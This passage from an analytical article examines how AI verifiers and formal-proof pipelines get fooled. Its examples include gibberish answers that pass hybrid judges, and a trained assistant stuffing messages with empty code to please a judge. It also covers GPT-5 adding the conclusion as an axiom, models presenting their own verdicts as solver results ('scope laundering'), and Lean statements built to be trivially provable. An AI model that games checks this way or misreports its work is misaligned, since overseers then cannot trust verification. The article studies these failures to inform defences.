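The hybrid accepts anything that either the rule or the judge accepts. The rule rejects gibberish, but the gibberish then goes to the judge, which can accept it. The hybrid therefore makes every false acceptance that either part would make, in exchange for fewer false rejections. Requiring both parts to accept, which means taking the minimum instead of the maximum, would block the gibberish but keep all of the rule's false rejections, which the judge was meant to correct.

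#### Why classifiers held up better

The researchers also attacked a range of model-based checkers directly, using 471 questions and 13 types of meaningless or misleading answer. Checkers that wrote out their reasoning were often easy to fool. Misleading opening phrases worked on the small judge 21.7% of the time before its extra training and 35.0% afterwards. None of the main types of attack succeeded more than 1.1% of the time against xVerify, a family of classifiers that return only a verdict.

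One of these classifiers then replaced the small judge in the hybrid. Throughout training, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. The trained model solved 21.7% of a set of competition problems, compared with 15.3% after training with the rule alone.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that a classifier is harder to fool because it writes no reasoning for an attacker to steer. That cannot be the full explanation, because the Qwen2.5-72B judge that accepted many empty answers in the tests by Zhao and colleagues also replied yes or no without writing its reasoning. Training a model specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones probably matters too.

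The study has two limitations. The small judge without extra training was also vulnerable to empty answers, at a rate of 23.6%, but the model in training never exploited this. The researchers suspect it was too weak to find the vulnerability, and a stronger model might find it. The study also relied on GPT-4o to detect hacking, although GPT-4o accepts some empty answers. It detected the gibberish but could have missed a subtler exploit.

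### An experiment with a known true score

Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this measurement problem by choosing a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of every output. The model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out the decision for all of them.

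A set of features is *sufficient* for a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is a *minimal reason* if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. When the invented shop refuses a refund for an opened blender on day 45, the date and the opened box are each a minimal reason on their own. When it approves a refund, the only minimal reason is the date and the condition of the box together.

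The true quality of an explanation depends on two numbers. P is the share of the features it cites that belong to some minimal reason. R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that it covers. The two combine into

F = 2PR / (P + R)

and the program subtracts penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length. Suppose that a decision has a single minimal reason with three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three has P = R = 1, so F = 1. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, has P = 3/8 and R = 1, so F is only 0.55.

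The researchers then built seven faulty checkers, each with one defect that real checkers might have. Before training, they measured the selection error of six of them on test explanations whose true quality they knew. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps against each checker while recording the true quality, which started at 0.731. The table gives both results where they trained twice. They also made versions of the noisy checker with other strengths.

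| Checker used in training | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, for comparison | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewards R but ignores P | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
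| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker, which led the model to pad its explanations, gives the eight-feature explanation in the example full marks because adding features to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. Its final score of 0.940 therefore did not reflect the fall in true quality. The checker that ignored P had the same gap, and its final score was 0.974 when true quality was 0.692.

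The checker that looked only at the decision did less harm than its selection error would suggest. The training method compares several responses to the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In 137 of the 150 steps, nearly all the responses stated the right decision, so they all got the same score and the model learned nothing.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the pattern in a formula. If s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the scores within a group differed,

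damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage here means the true quality lost compared with training on the exact score. β was 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. An overrating checker does more damage because it rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, whereas an underrating checker mostly wastes good examples. The researchers fitted these values after the training runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software, both values were less than a third as large, but overrating still did more damage.

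#### Why the language model did no harm

Training against the language model ended at 0.865, just below the 0.871 average for the exact score. The researchers had informally expected the language model to be hacked because it scored generously at the start.

Unlike the judges described earlier, the language model only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the program calculated the score from that list. Flattery or confident reasoning could therefore raise the score only by changing the list. In the test after training, the language model also ranked explanations fairly accurately and tended to underrate them. The result supports giving a language model a small, well-defined task inside a checker, but it does not show that a language model can safely judge overall quality.

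The training may also have been too short for an exploit to appear. The only run with the language model lasted 150 steps, whereas the hacking in *From Accuracy to Robustness* appeared after about 450 steps and the invented-policy trick after at least 700. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison.

The experiment used small models and one type of task. In ten repeat runs with different software and two small models, the sufficiency checker always lowered true quality, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for this difference, and none accounted for it. They also tried training on 14 real public policies. The reasons for those decisions were so simple that the model had little left to learn, and no checker did measurable damage.

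### A checker that combined rules with a judge

Another way to limit a judge's role is to let rules decide everything that they can. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark that tests AI assistants on a simulated smartphone, with tasks such as rescheduling a meeting or replying to an email. Its checker compares each action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions written by people. Rules check the exact details, such as which email the assistant answered, as well as the order and timing of the actions. A language model judges only the flexible parts, such as the wording of the reply. Unlike in the maths hybrid, the judge cannot overturn a rejection by the rules, because every check must succeed.

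People graded 450 attempts by hand. Of the attempts the checker accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. For a language model that judged whole attempts on its own, the figures were 53% and 83%. The combination nearly eliminated false acceptances and reduced false rejections.

The researchers then used an early version of the checker to train an assistant, which learned to exploit it in search tasks, such as working out which city most of the user's friends live in. The only action to check in these tasks is the final message to the user, so the check depends almost entirely on the judge. The assistant learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information, and the judge accepted it.

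Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later training. This check also relies on a language model, so it can still be persuaded, though it may be harder to fool because its question is narrower.

### Did the attacks move?

A proper test of relocation would count successful attacks at every stage before and after a replacement, and none of these studies does that. *From Accuracy to Robustness* comes closest, and its result is evidence against relocation. When the rule was used alone, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment and no new exploit appeared. However, the rule rejected some correct answers, which probably explains why the best hybrid scored 2.3 points higher. This was also an easy case for a rule, because every question already came with the right answer.

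When nobody can supply the correct answer, a developer has to write a rule that checks something measurable instead, and this substitute can be worse than the judge. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, replacing the language model with the sufficiency rule would have produced a final true quality of 0.667 instead of 0.865. The rule would have created a new weakness, which is not strictly relocation because the language model had suffered no attacks that could move. Test suites have similar gaps, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found ways to pass 409 of 1,860 AI agent tasks without doing them.

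Gaia2 looks most like a case where the attack moved, because rules did most of the checking and the successful attack fooled the AI judge that handled the rest. However, the researchers did not report training an assistant against the judge alone. The same exploit might have appeared in that setup too, in which case the rules didn't move it.

The attackers in all three comparisons were models in training, which find weaknesses by trial and error, whereas a person who has read the rules could choose a target deliberately. The experiments also offered few targets besides the judge or the rule itself. A maths answer needs little translation before a rule can compare it with the reference, and no language model puts the reward into words before it is used in training. Even if attacks do tend to move to the translation or the report of the verdict, these experiments were unlikely to show it.

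## Can the translation into logic be gamed?

A reasoning problem in ordinary language needs far more translation than a maths answer does. A language model has to turn every relevant sentence into a formal statement before a solver or proof checker can start, and a mistake in one statement can change the verdict.

In an invented example, a customer orders a kettle and a blender. The customer has already used the blender, but the text that reaches the system omits this. The model writes each sentence of the text as an *axiom*, a statement that the checker takes as true without proof, and writes the conclusion as a *goal* to prove.

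| | Ordinary language | Formal text |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Every unopened item qualifies for a refund. | ∀x (Unopened(x) → Refundable(x)) |
| Axiom 2 | Something in the order is unopened. | ∃x (InOrder(x) ∧ Unopened(x)) |
| Axiom 3 | The blender is in the order. | InOrder(blender) |
| Goal | The blender qualifies for a refund. | Refundable(blender) |

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is an x", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The right answer is "uncertain". The goal does not follow from the axioms, because the unopened item could be the kettle, and the opposite doesn't follow either.

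Suppose the model confuses "something" with "everything" and writes axiom 2 as ∀x (InOrder(x) → Unopened(x)). The blender is in the order, so the axioms imply that it is unopened and qualifies for a refund. Every step is valid, but the conclusion is false. The model could get the same result by translating all three sentences correctly and adding a fourth axiom, Refundable(blender), which assumes the goal. Lean's kernel would accept both proofs, since it checks only whether the goal follows from the axioms and has no access to the original sentences.

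Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort such errors into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | An axiom misstates its sentence, for instance through a wrong quantifier, a lost "not", a reversed "if" or a wrong name. | "Something in the order is unopened" becomes "everything in the order is unopened". |
| Fabrication | An axiom has no basis in the text, or is the goal itself. | The model adds "the blender qualifies for a refund". |
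| Omission | A sentence, or a condition inside one, is missing. | "Every unopened item qualifies" becomes "every item qualifies". |
| Contradiction | Two axioms contradict each other, which makes it possible to prove anything. | "The blender is unopened" appears alongside "the blender is not unopened". |

Many translation errors only stop a proof from working. Kim and colleagues reserve the term *formalization gaming* for errors that let a proof succeed when it would have failed under a faithful translation. The definition depends on the outcome, so it covers accidental errors as well as deliberate ones.

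### Two models, with and without a locked translation

Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. Each problem gave premises in English and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. The researchers ran every condition three times.

At first, the model wrote the axioms, the goal and the proof in a single pass, and could revise them if Lean reported errors. The researchers tried three versions of this setup. In the first, the model chose its own answer. In the second, they told it which answer to prove and ran each problem in both directions, so a model that translated faithfully should have failed in at least one. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of a model admitting failure.

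Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically gamed the translation. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs, but the models rarely forced a proof. When told what to prove, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Each model proved the same statement both true and false in 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from the FOLIO collection. Most of these problems were faulty, usually because their premises contradicted each other, and at most four remained after the researchers removed the faulty ones. When the models chose their own answers, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right.

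The hint may have had some effect, though. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 proofs that had led to a wrong answer and blamed the translation for 29 of them. It blamed the translation in 17 of the 49 cases with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it. A valid proof from a faithful translation shouldn't give a wrong answer, so the other 95 cases presumably reflect faulty problems or mistakes by the judge.

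The researchers then separated translation from proof, which seems a natural safeguard. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the goal and left a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it received this text and the original problem, with an instruction to fill in the proof and change nothing else.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs in this condition (303 problems, three times each). Two of those runs were on faulty problems and were excluded. In 59 of the remaining 105, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself. Another 17 additions were common knowledge that the premises did not state, 13 were inventions and 12 created a contradiction. The additions tended to follow failed attempts. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others.

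DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. Its errors came earlier, in the translation, so comparing the two stages did not reveal them.

One problem shows the difference. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A formal proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning had already included the remark that this reading would "make the theorem trivial". It correctly answered "true", and the judge missed the mistranslation.

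Wrong answers of "true" or "false" became much more common once the translation was locked:

| Condition | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, model chooses the answer | 25 | 27 |
| Translation locked before the proof | 127 | 111 |

#### How far this is relocation

This is the clearest small-scale case of relocation, because the models, the problems and the kernel stayed the same and only the arrangement of the stages changed. The kernel worked correctly throughout. Although the translation was supposedly fixed, GPT-5 introduced unfaithful axioms in the proving stage, where it should not have been adding any. Kim and colleagues write that the separation "relocates unfaithfulness rather than resolving it".

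The errors moved, but wrong answers also rose four- to fivefold. The design of the experiment probably explains part of this increase. The first stage had no information about which answer it would have to support, and the second could not send back a bad translation. The axioms were also locked only by an instruction. A program that rejected any change to them would have stopped all 107 additions, because the researchers found those additions by checking for such changes, but it would not have prevented DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations.

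The evidence is also limited to two models from 2025 and a few hundred short problems. The researchers looked for unfaithful translations mainly where something else had already gone wrong, and used a language model to judge them. When they checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six where it had missed a subtle error. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the error.

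### Translation under training pressure

The models in this experiment also received no reward for a successful proof. When models are trained with reinforcement learning to pass the checker, gaming appears quickly.

*FormaRL* (2025) trained a translator using a syntax check on its formal statements and a language model that checked whether they matched the original problems. With only the syntax check, the translator soon learned to produce the same simple statement for every problem, which was irrelevant but always had correct syntax. It copied ordinary language from the problem into its answer when trained with only the language model's check, which kept the meaning but was not a translation.

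A model that writes proofs can also change what it has to prove. In *GAR* (2025), such a model learned to simplify the statements it received, and by the fourth step of training it had modified 74% of them at least once. A penalty kept the rate below 40%. The training system in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) checked that the theorem was unchanged but let the model edit the formal text around it. The model exploited this, and 97.9% of its proofs for 1,024 training problems passed Lean's syntax check. After the developers fixed the reward and resumed training from an earlier point, 69.8% passed.

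All three added a check or penalty to control the problem. However, *FormaRL* uses a language model to check meaning, and warns that a translator might learn to exploit it. Checking a translation against ordinary language usually reintroduces a checker that can be persuaded.

### Rewording and added noise

People outside the system can't change its reward, but they choose the words it translates. Several studies have measured how much the wording matters.

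Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put irrelevant sentences in front of logic problems. These were facts from Wikipedia, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or truisms such as "True is not false". Seven models either answered directly in ordinary language or translated the problem for a theorem prover. Direct answers remained 73% to 74% accurate on average, while accuracy with the prover fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. Logical statements and truisms reduced accuracy most because the models tried to translate them too.

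Most of this loss came from translations that the prover could not read, which left the system to guess. Sending error messages back to the models reduced the number of unreadable translations but did not consistently raise accuracy, so many of the repaired translations probably had the wrong meaning. Such repairs can make matters worse, because an unreadable translation is at least a visible failure.

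Hoppe and colleagues also inserted a "not" into a premise to reverse the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average, whether or not the models used a prover. Syntax errors did not increase, which suggests that the models often mistranslated the negated sentence. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Changes that preserve the meaning have less predictable effects. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2026) had two models translate mathematical statements and paraphrases of them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated its own paraphrases instead of the originals, the share of its Lean translations that compiled at the first attempt rose from 37% to 47%. The same paraphrases lowered GPT-4o-mini's share from 10% to 7%. Moore and Shah produced the paraphrases by translating formal statements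 back into English, so the new wording may have followed the formal structure more closely than the original did. Compiling also shows only that Lean can read a translation, which may still be unfaithful to the original statement.

*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) tested smaller and better controlled changes, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". For four OpenAI models, the translations before and after the change were provably equivalent in only 19% to 56% of pairs. When a pair failed this test, it was usually because at least one translation did not compile, often because the model had used a name that does not exist in Lean's mathematical library. When both compiled, they were nearly always equivalent. The overall share that compiled hardly changed (11.7% before and 11.4% after for GPT-5.4 on undergraduate theorems),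 so rewording mostly affected which statements failed.

A translation that doesn't compile leads to a false rejection rather than a false acceptance, provided the system treats a failed translation as a refusal. The airline gates described earlier instead let the action go ahead when they crash. In a system like that, wording that makes the translation fail is as effective for an attacker as wording that makes it inaccurate.

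#### Translators that repair what they translate

The results are less reassuring for whole proofs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made 2,637 small edits to mathematical statements and proofs, many of which introduced an error. For example, an edit might change a correct step in a proof from 2x = 14 to 2x = 16. A faithful translation would keep the error so that Lean could expose it.

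Seven models translated the edited texts. When an edit changed a number or symbol in a proof, the five models that were general-purpose or built to find proofs kept the change in only 6.3% of the outputs where the researchers could tell whether it had been kept. In the rest, they restored the original. Two systems designed for translating proofs kept more of the edits, but still only 41.8% and 26.1%. Given a proof that rewrote 4 as 5², the better of the two, ProofBridge, changed the 5² back to 2². When the researchers deleted the justification for a step, the models usually supplied one.

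Repairs like these are harmless when the aim is to find out whether a theorem is true, but they cause false acceptances when the aim is to check somebody's argument, because Lean approves a proof that the person never gave. A student could get full marks for a proof with a gap. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a chatbot that turned a proof with a wrong factorisation into a correct Lean proof.

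Edits to the statement survived more often than edits to the proof. ProofBridge kept about 80% of them on competition problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only general-purpose model in the test, kept less than a quarter. The instructions may have contributed to the repairs, since they required Lean code that compiles, and a faithful copy of an error often won't compile.

### Accidents and attacks

None of these studies of wording involved an attacker. Hoppe and colleagues call their noise "adversarial", but they drew the sentences at random. Feng and colleagues applied fixed rules. Gui and colleagues did not test edits designed to fool a particular model, which they leave to future work. The figures therefore show how fragile translation is when nobody is trying to break it.

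An attacker can search for a rare wording that the model mistranslates. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one wording in 50 makes the shop's model enter "unopened" for a used blender. Honest customers will cause this error 2% of the time, but a dishonest customer who can submit 50 different wordings has a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Limiting the number of attempts would lower that chance even if the translation became no more reliable.

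Random tests also count every error equally, whereas an attacker cares whether an error approves an invalid request or rejects a valid one. Most of the failures that Feng and colleagues found would not help someone who wants a refund, though they would help someone who wants to block other people's valid requests. The habit of repairing proofs is more useful to a cheat, because a plausible proof with one wrong step might be enough, without any search for a special wording.

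### What the text leaves unsaid

A translation can also fail because the original text relies on things that everyone understands and nobody writes down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with real non-disclosure agreements. Given a clause P and a claim H about the agreement, a solver called Z3 tested whether they could be true together:

- P entails H if P and not-H cannot both be true.
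- P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true.
- In all other cases the result is "neutral".

The researchers relabelled 400 existing examples by this strict standard. In 71 of them, a claim that the original annotators had thought followed from the clause became neutral. One clause, for instance, lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The clause doesn't guarantee that the agreement states this purpose, so it doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may not use the information for purposes the agreement doesn't state, though most readers would probably think it does.

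Five language models then translated a larger set of 610 examples for Z3. Each model also gave its own verdict on the formal text.

| Model | Accuracy of the model's own verdict | Accuracy of Z3's verdict | Formal text that Z3 could not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
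| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

For three of the five models, the solver did little or no better than the 48% that always answering "neutral" would have scored. Much of the gap comes from code that did not run. Otherwise, the typical mistake was a false rejection. With DeepSeek's translations, Z3 returned "neutral" for claims that did follow from the clause in 21.5% of all examples, and made the reverse mistake in 1.1%. The reasoning was sound, but the formal text lacked an assumption that the argument needed.

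The researchers' instructions included the obvious remedy, which is to have the translator write down the missing assumptions, but the models invented some. One clause required the parties to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions, further obligations and a rule about which duties outlast the contract, none of which were in the clause. With Qwen's translations, Z3 wrongly found that the claim followed in 12.6% of examples.

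The translator therefore has to decide which unstated assumptions are reasonable, and the solver cannot check that decision. An interested party could try to influence it by presenting a convenient assumption as common practice, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. Even careful people find this decision hard. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels and mostly disagreed about whether a claim followed or was neutral. Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, and having a lawyer decide whether to accept them.

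All five language models were more accurate when they reasoned over the formal text themselves instead of leaving that to the solver. However, Wang and colleagues had asked for the verdict that the solver would give, and the models often presented something else as the result of formal reasoning. The researchers call this "scope laundering", and it happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, including cases where the code was invalid. A model that does this can still be persuaded, even though its answer looks like a solver's.

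### Automated Reasoning checks in practice

AWS has sold a translate-then-solve system to businesses since 2025. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that an AI system's answers follow a company's rules, but the technical documentation limits the guarantee to the solver's step.

In the parental-leave example, the language models translate an employee's message using the company's written description of each variable. If the description for length of service says only "How long the employee has worked", the models may not correctly translate a message that mentions two years of service. AWS advises companies to state that two years means 24 months and calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

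The system's confidence score is the share of its translating models that agree on the meaning of a text. The company sets a threshold between 0 and 1. If the score falls below it, the system reports that the text is ambiguous and shows the competing readings. A threshold of 0.9 produces fewer definite verdicts and fewer wrong ones than a threshold of 0.5.

Agreement between models is good evidence against random mistakes, because two models are unlikely to make the same one by chance, but it is much weaker evidence against mistakes that the models share. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, models from several developers nearly always undid an edit by restoring the same original text, so a vote among them would often have given high confidence to an unfaithful translation. Those tests used mathematical proofs, and short statements about parental leave are probably easier to translate. The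 same problem could still arise wherever a text differs from what the models would predict.

Errors in the company's policy can be more serious, because they affect every later case. AWS warns against rules without a condition. If a policy contains the bare statement eligibleForParentalLeave, the solver treats it as an axiom, and every employee counts as eligible. This is the same mistake as adding the conclusion to the axioms, except that it is in the policy itself. To help people find such errors, the system links each rule to the sentences in the source document that support it.

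AWS states in its documentation, under the heading "No prompt injection protection", that the system validates whatever text it receives, even if someone has manipulated it. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions for a language model in text that it will read. An attacker could aim such instructions at the models that translate text into logic, and the solver could not detect them.

Another weak point is that if any part of a submission is encoded, the system may not evaluate any of it, including the parts in plain English. An application that treats no objection as approval would then let the whole text through. AWS recommends using its separate content filters to detect and block prompt injection, so a system built around a solver still depends on a different kind of checker to screen its input.

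## Does a checked proof prove the claim that was made?

In mathematics, the most important translation is often that of a single statement into formal language. If someone announces a theorem and says Lean has checked the proof, the formal statement is proved, but the announced theorem may mean something else.

### A statement and its proof

A statement and its proof are separate pieces of Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives one line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

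∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

ℕ stands for the natural numbers. The line means that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the Lean statement is false.

The line still compiles, because compiling shows only that a statement is well formed, but nobody can write a proof of it that compiles. The mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement too strong, and the worst outcome is a false rejection.

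Mistakes that make the formal statement weaker than the original claim are more dangerous, because anyone who wants to get a false claim past Lean needs one. A slide from a course at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Vietnam, shows a formal version of "every prime greater than 2 is odd" with an added premise that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the statement applies to no numbers, and Lean accepts a very short proof. The original claim is true, but the same premise would let someone "prove" that every prime is even.

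### How much there is to read

Most mathematicians who know Lean would notice the zero in the one-line Fermat statement. Other statements are much harder to check because they use terms that someone must first define in Lean.

Lean's main library, Mathlib, supplies many of these definitions. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Xena considers it trustworthy because human experts check it carefully. When Mathlib lacks a term, the person or AI model writing the statement has to define it. An error in that definition changes what the statement means, but the statement looks the same.

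In November 2026, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of the finite groups used to describe symmetry, is a larger case. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof, and its statement file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including definitions of all the exceptional cases, called sporadic groups. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

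A person who wants to know what Axiom proved can therefore skip about 98% of the imported code, because the kernel has checked it. That still leaves 5,600 lines of advanced mathematics, which is a lot to read.

According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. However, this argument only covers errors that make the statement too strong. If a definition let too many groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, so a successful proof would not reveal the error.

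### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these (13%), the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

One of the papers OpenAI published with Lean code presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement, though not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the papers' headline results, and Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

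Nobody attacked the checker here, and the code proves what it states. But readers may see Lean code next to a paper and assume that it covers the result in the title. A sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code, and a kernel would catch that kind of mistake. Where the Lean code stops at an intermediate result, the rest of the argument is no better protected than those three papers were.

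Xena reports no reason to expect problems in the other papers, but notes that nobody has systematically compared their formal statements with the written ones. The figure of 38 is not an estimate of how many statements are wrong.

Sometimes the Lean code proves the main result but not everything else in the papers. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, which is what makes calculus possible on it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the accompanying Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean theorem does not include that claim.

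### A misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately created a mismatch using a form of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q.

His formal version did not require p + q = n. It required only that subtracting n from p + q gives zero. In ordinary arithmetic these conditions are the same. But natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero:

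a ∸ b = max(a − b, 0)

Under this rule, 6 ∸ 20 = 0, so the condition (p + q) ∸ n = 0 holds whenever p + q ≤ n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even n from 6 upwards, which makes the statement easy to prove.

Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, an online proof-checking service, and it passed all six kernel checks. That result was correct, since the statement is true as written. He then tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 and 3 add up to the target for only one of them, 6.

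Checking the proof with six kernels protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a statement that means the wrong thing, because all six received the same statement.

The experiment shows that this kind of deception is possible, but not that it would often work. Karazoupis wrote both the statement and the proof. According to Comparator's documentation, someone trustworthy has to supply the statement, and his proof would have failed against a correct version of Goldbach's conjecture. His version is also short enough for an expert to spot the trick. He argues that the same flaw would be much harder to find in a development of several million lines, although it would still have to be in the final statement or in a definition it uses.

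### Questions that become trivial

Competition problems often ask for an answer ("find the smallest number such that…"), but Lean needs a statement to prove. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of turning a question into a statement, each with a drawback. The table applies them to the invented problem of finding the smallest natural number n for which 2ⁿ is greater than 1,000. The answer is 10, since 2⁹ = 512 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

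| Approach | Formal statement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Include the answer | 10 is the smallest n with 2ⁿ > 1,000. | The translator has to know the answer already. |
| Leave a blank | x is the smallest n with 2ⁿ > 1,000, where x is still undefined. | The prover has to edit the statement to fill in x. |
| Say that an answer exists | There is a smallest n with 2ⁿ > 1,000. | A proof need not find the answer. |

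The third statement can be proved without mentioning 10. Some n works, such as 50, and every nonempty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. If the translator also drops the word "smallest", 50 is a complete solution.

Other kinds of question are even easier to trivialise. "Is this conjecture true?" can become "the answer is either yes or no", which can be proved without finding the answer. "Find all the solutions" can become "there is a set that contains exactly the solutions", which holds for any problem. Hirtz and colleagues warn of shortcuts for these two kinds of question, which they call the "Polarity Cheat" and the "Triviality Trap". They also describe translations that replace a difficult condition with True, which needs no real proof, or that add a premise nothing can satisfy.

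A translation can misstate the original problem without anyone intending it to. When a draft fails to compile and the model is given only the error message, the easiest fix is often to remove or trivialise the part that caused the error. Hirtz and colleagues therefore built Sage, a system in which a language model also compares each draft with the original problem and suggests corrections where the meaning differs.

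The test of Sage used 300 competition problems, nearly all of which asked for an answer. Without access to solutions, models that translated in a single step wrote a guessed answer into the statement 70.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Sage. With four attempts per problem, Sage produced a translation that compiled and passed the test of meaning for 73.3% of the problems. A model specially trained for such translations did so for 42.0%.

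### The written proof and the Lean proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the paper's argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization.

In one task, an AI model is given a correct Lean statement of the theorem. It uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts a proof. In the other, the model has to translate a whole text into Lean, including every definition, intermediate result and argument, without changing its meaning.

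Success at the first task proves the theorem but does not show that the written proof is correct. The earlier tests of proof translation showed that models often repair or replace the argument they are given.

The mathematicians' main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of these equations can break down even when the starting conditions and the forces on the fluid are smooth. The accompanying code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains Lean proofs for ordinary three-dimensional space and for space that repeats periodically.

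Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen do not dispute these theorems. They compared some of the paper's intermediate results with the nearest equivalents in the Lean code. One of these, Lemma 8.6, concerns a function F and a second function, N⁻¹F, obtained by reversing a type of differentiation. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest size that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. Leaving out some details, the two versions are:

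Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

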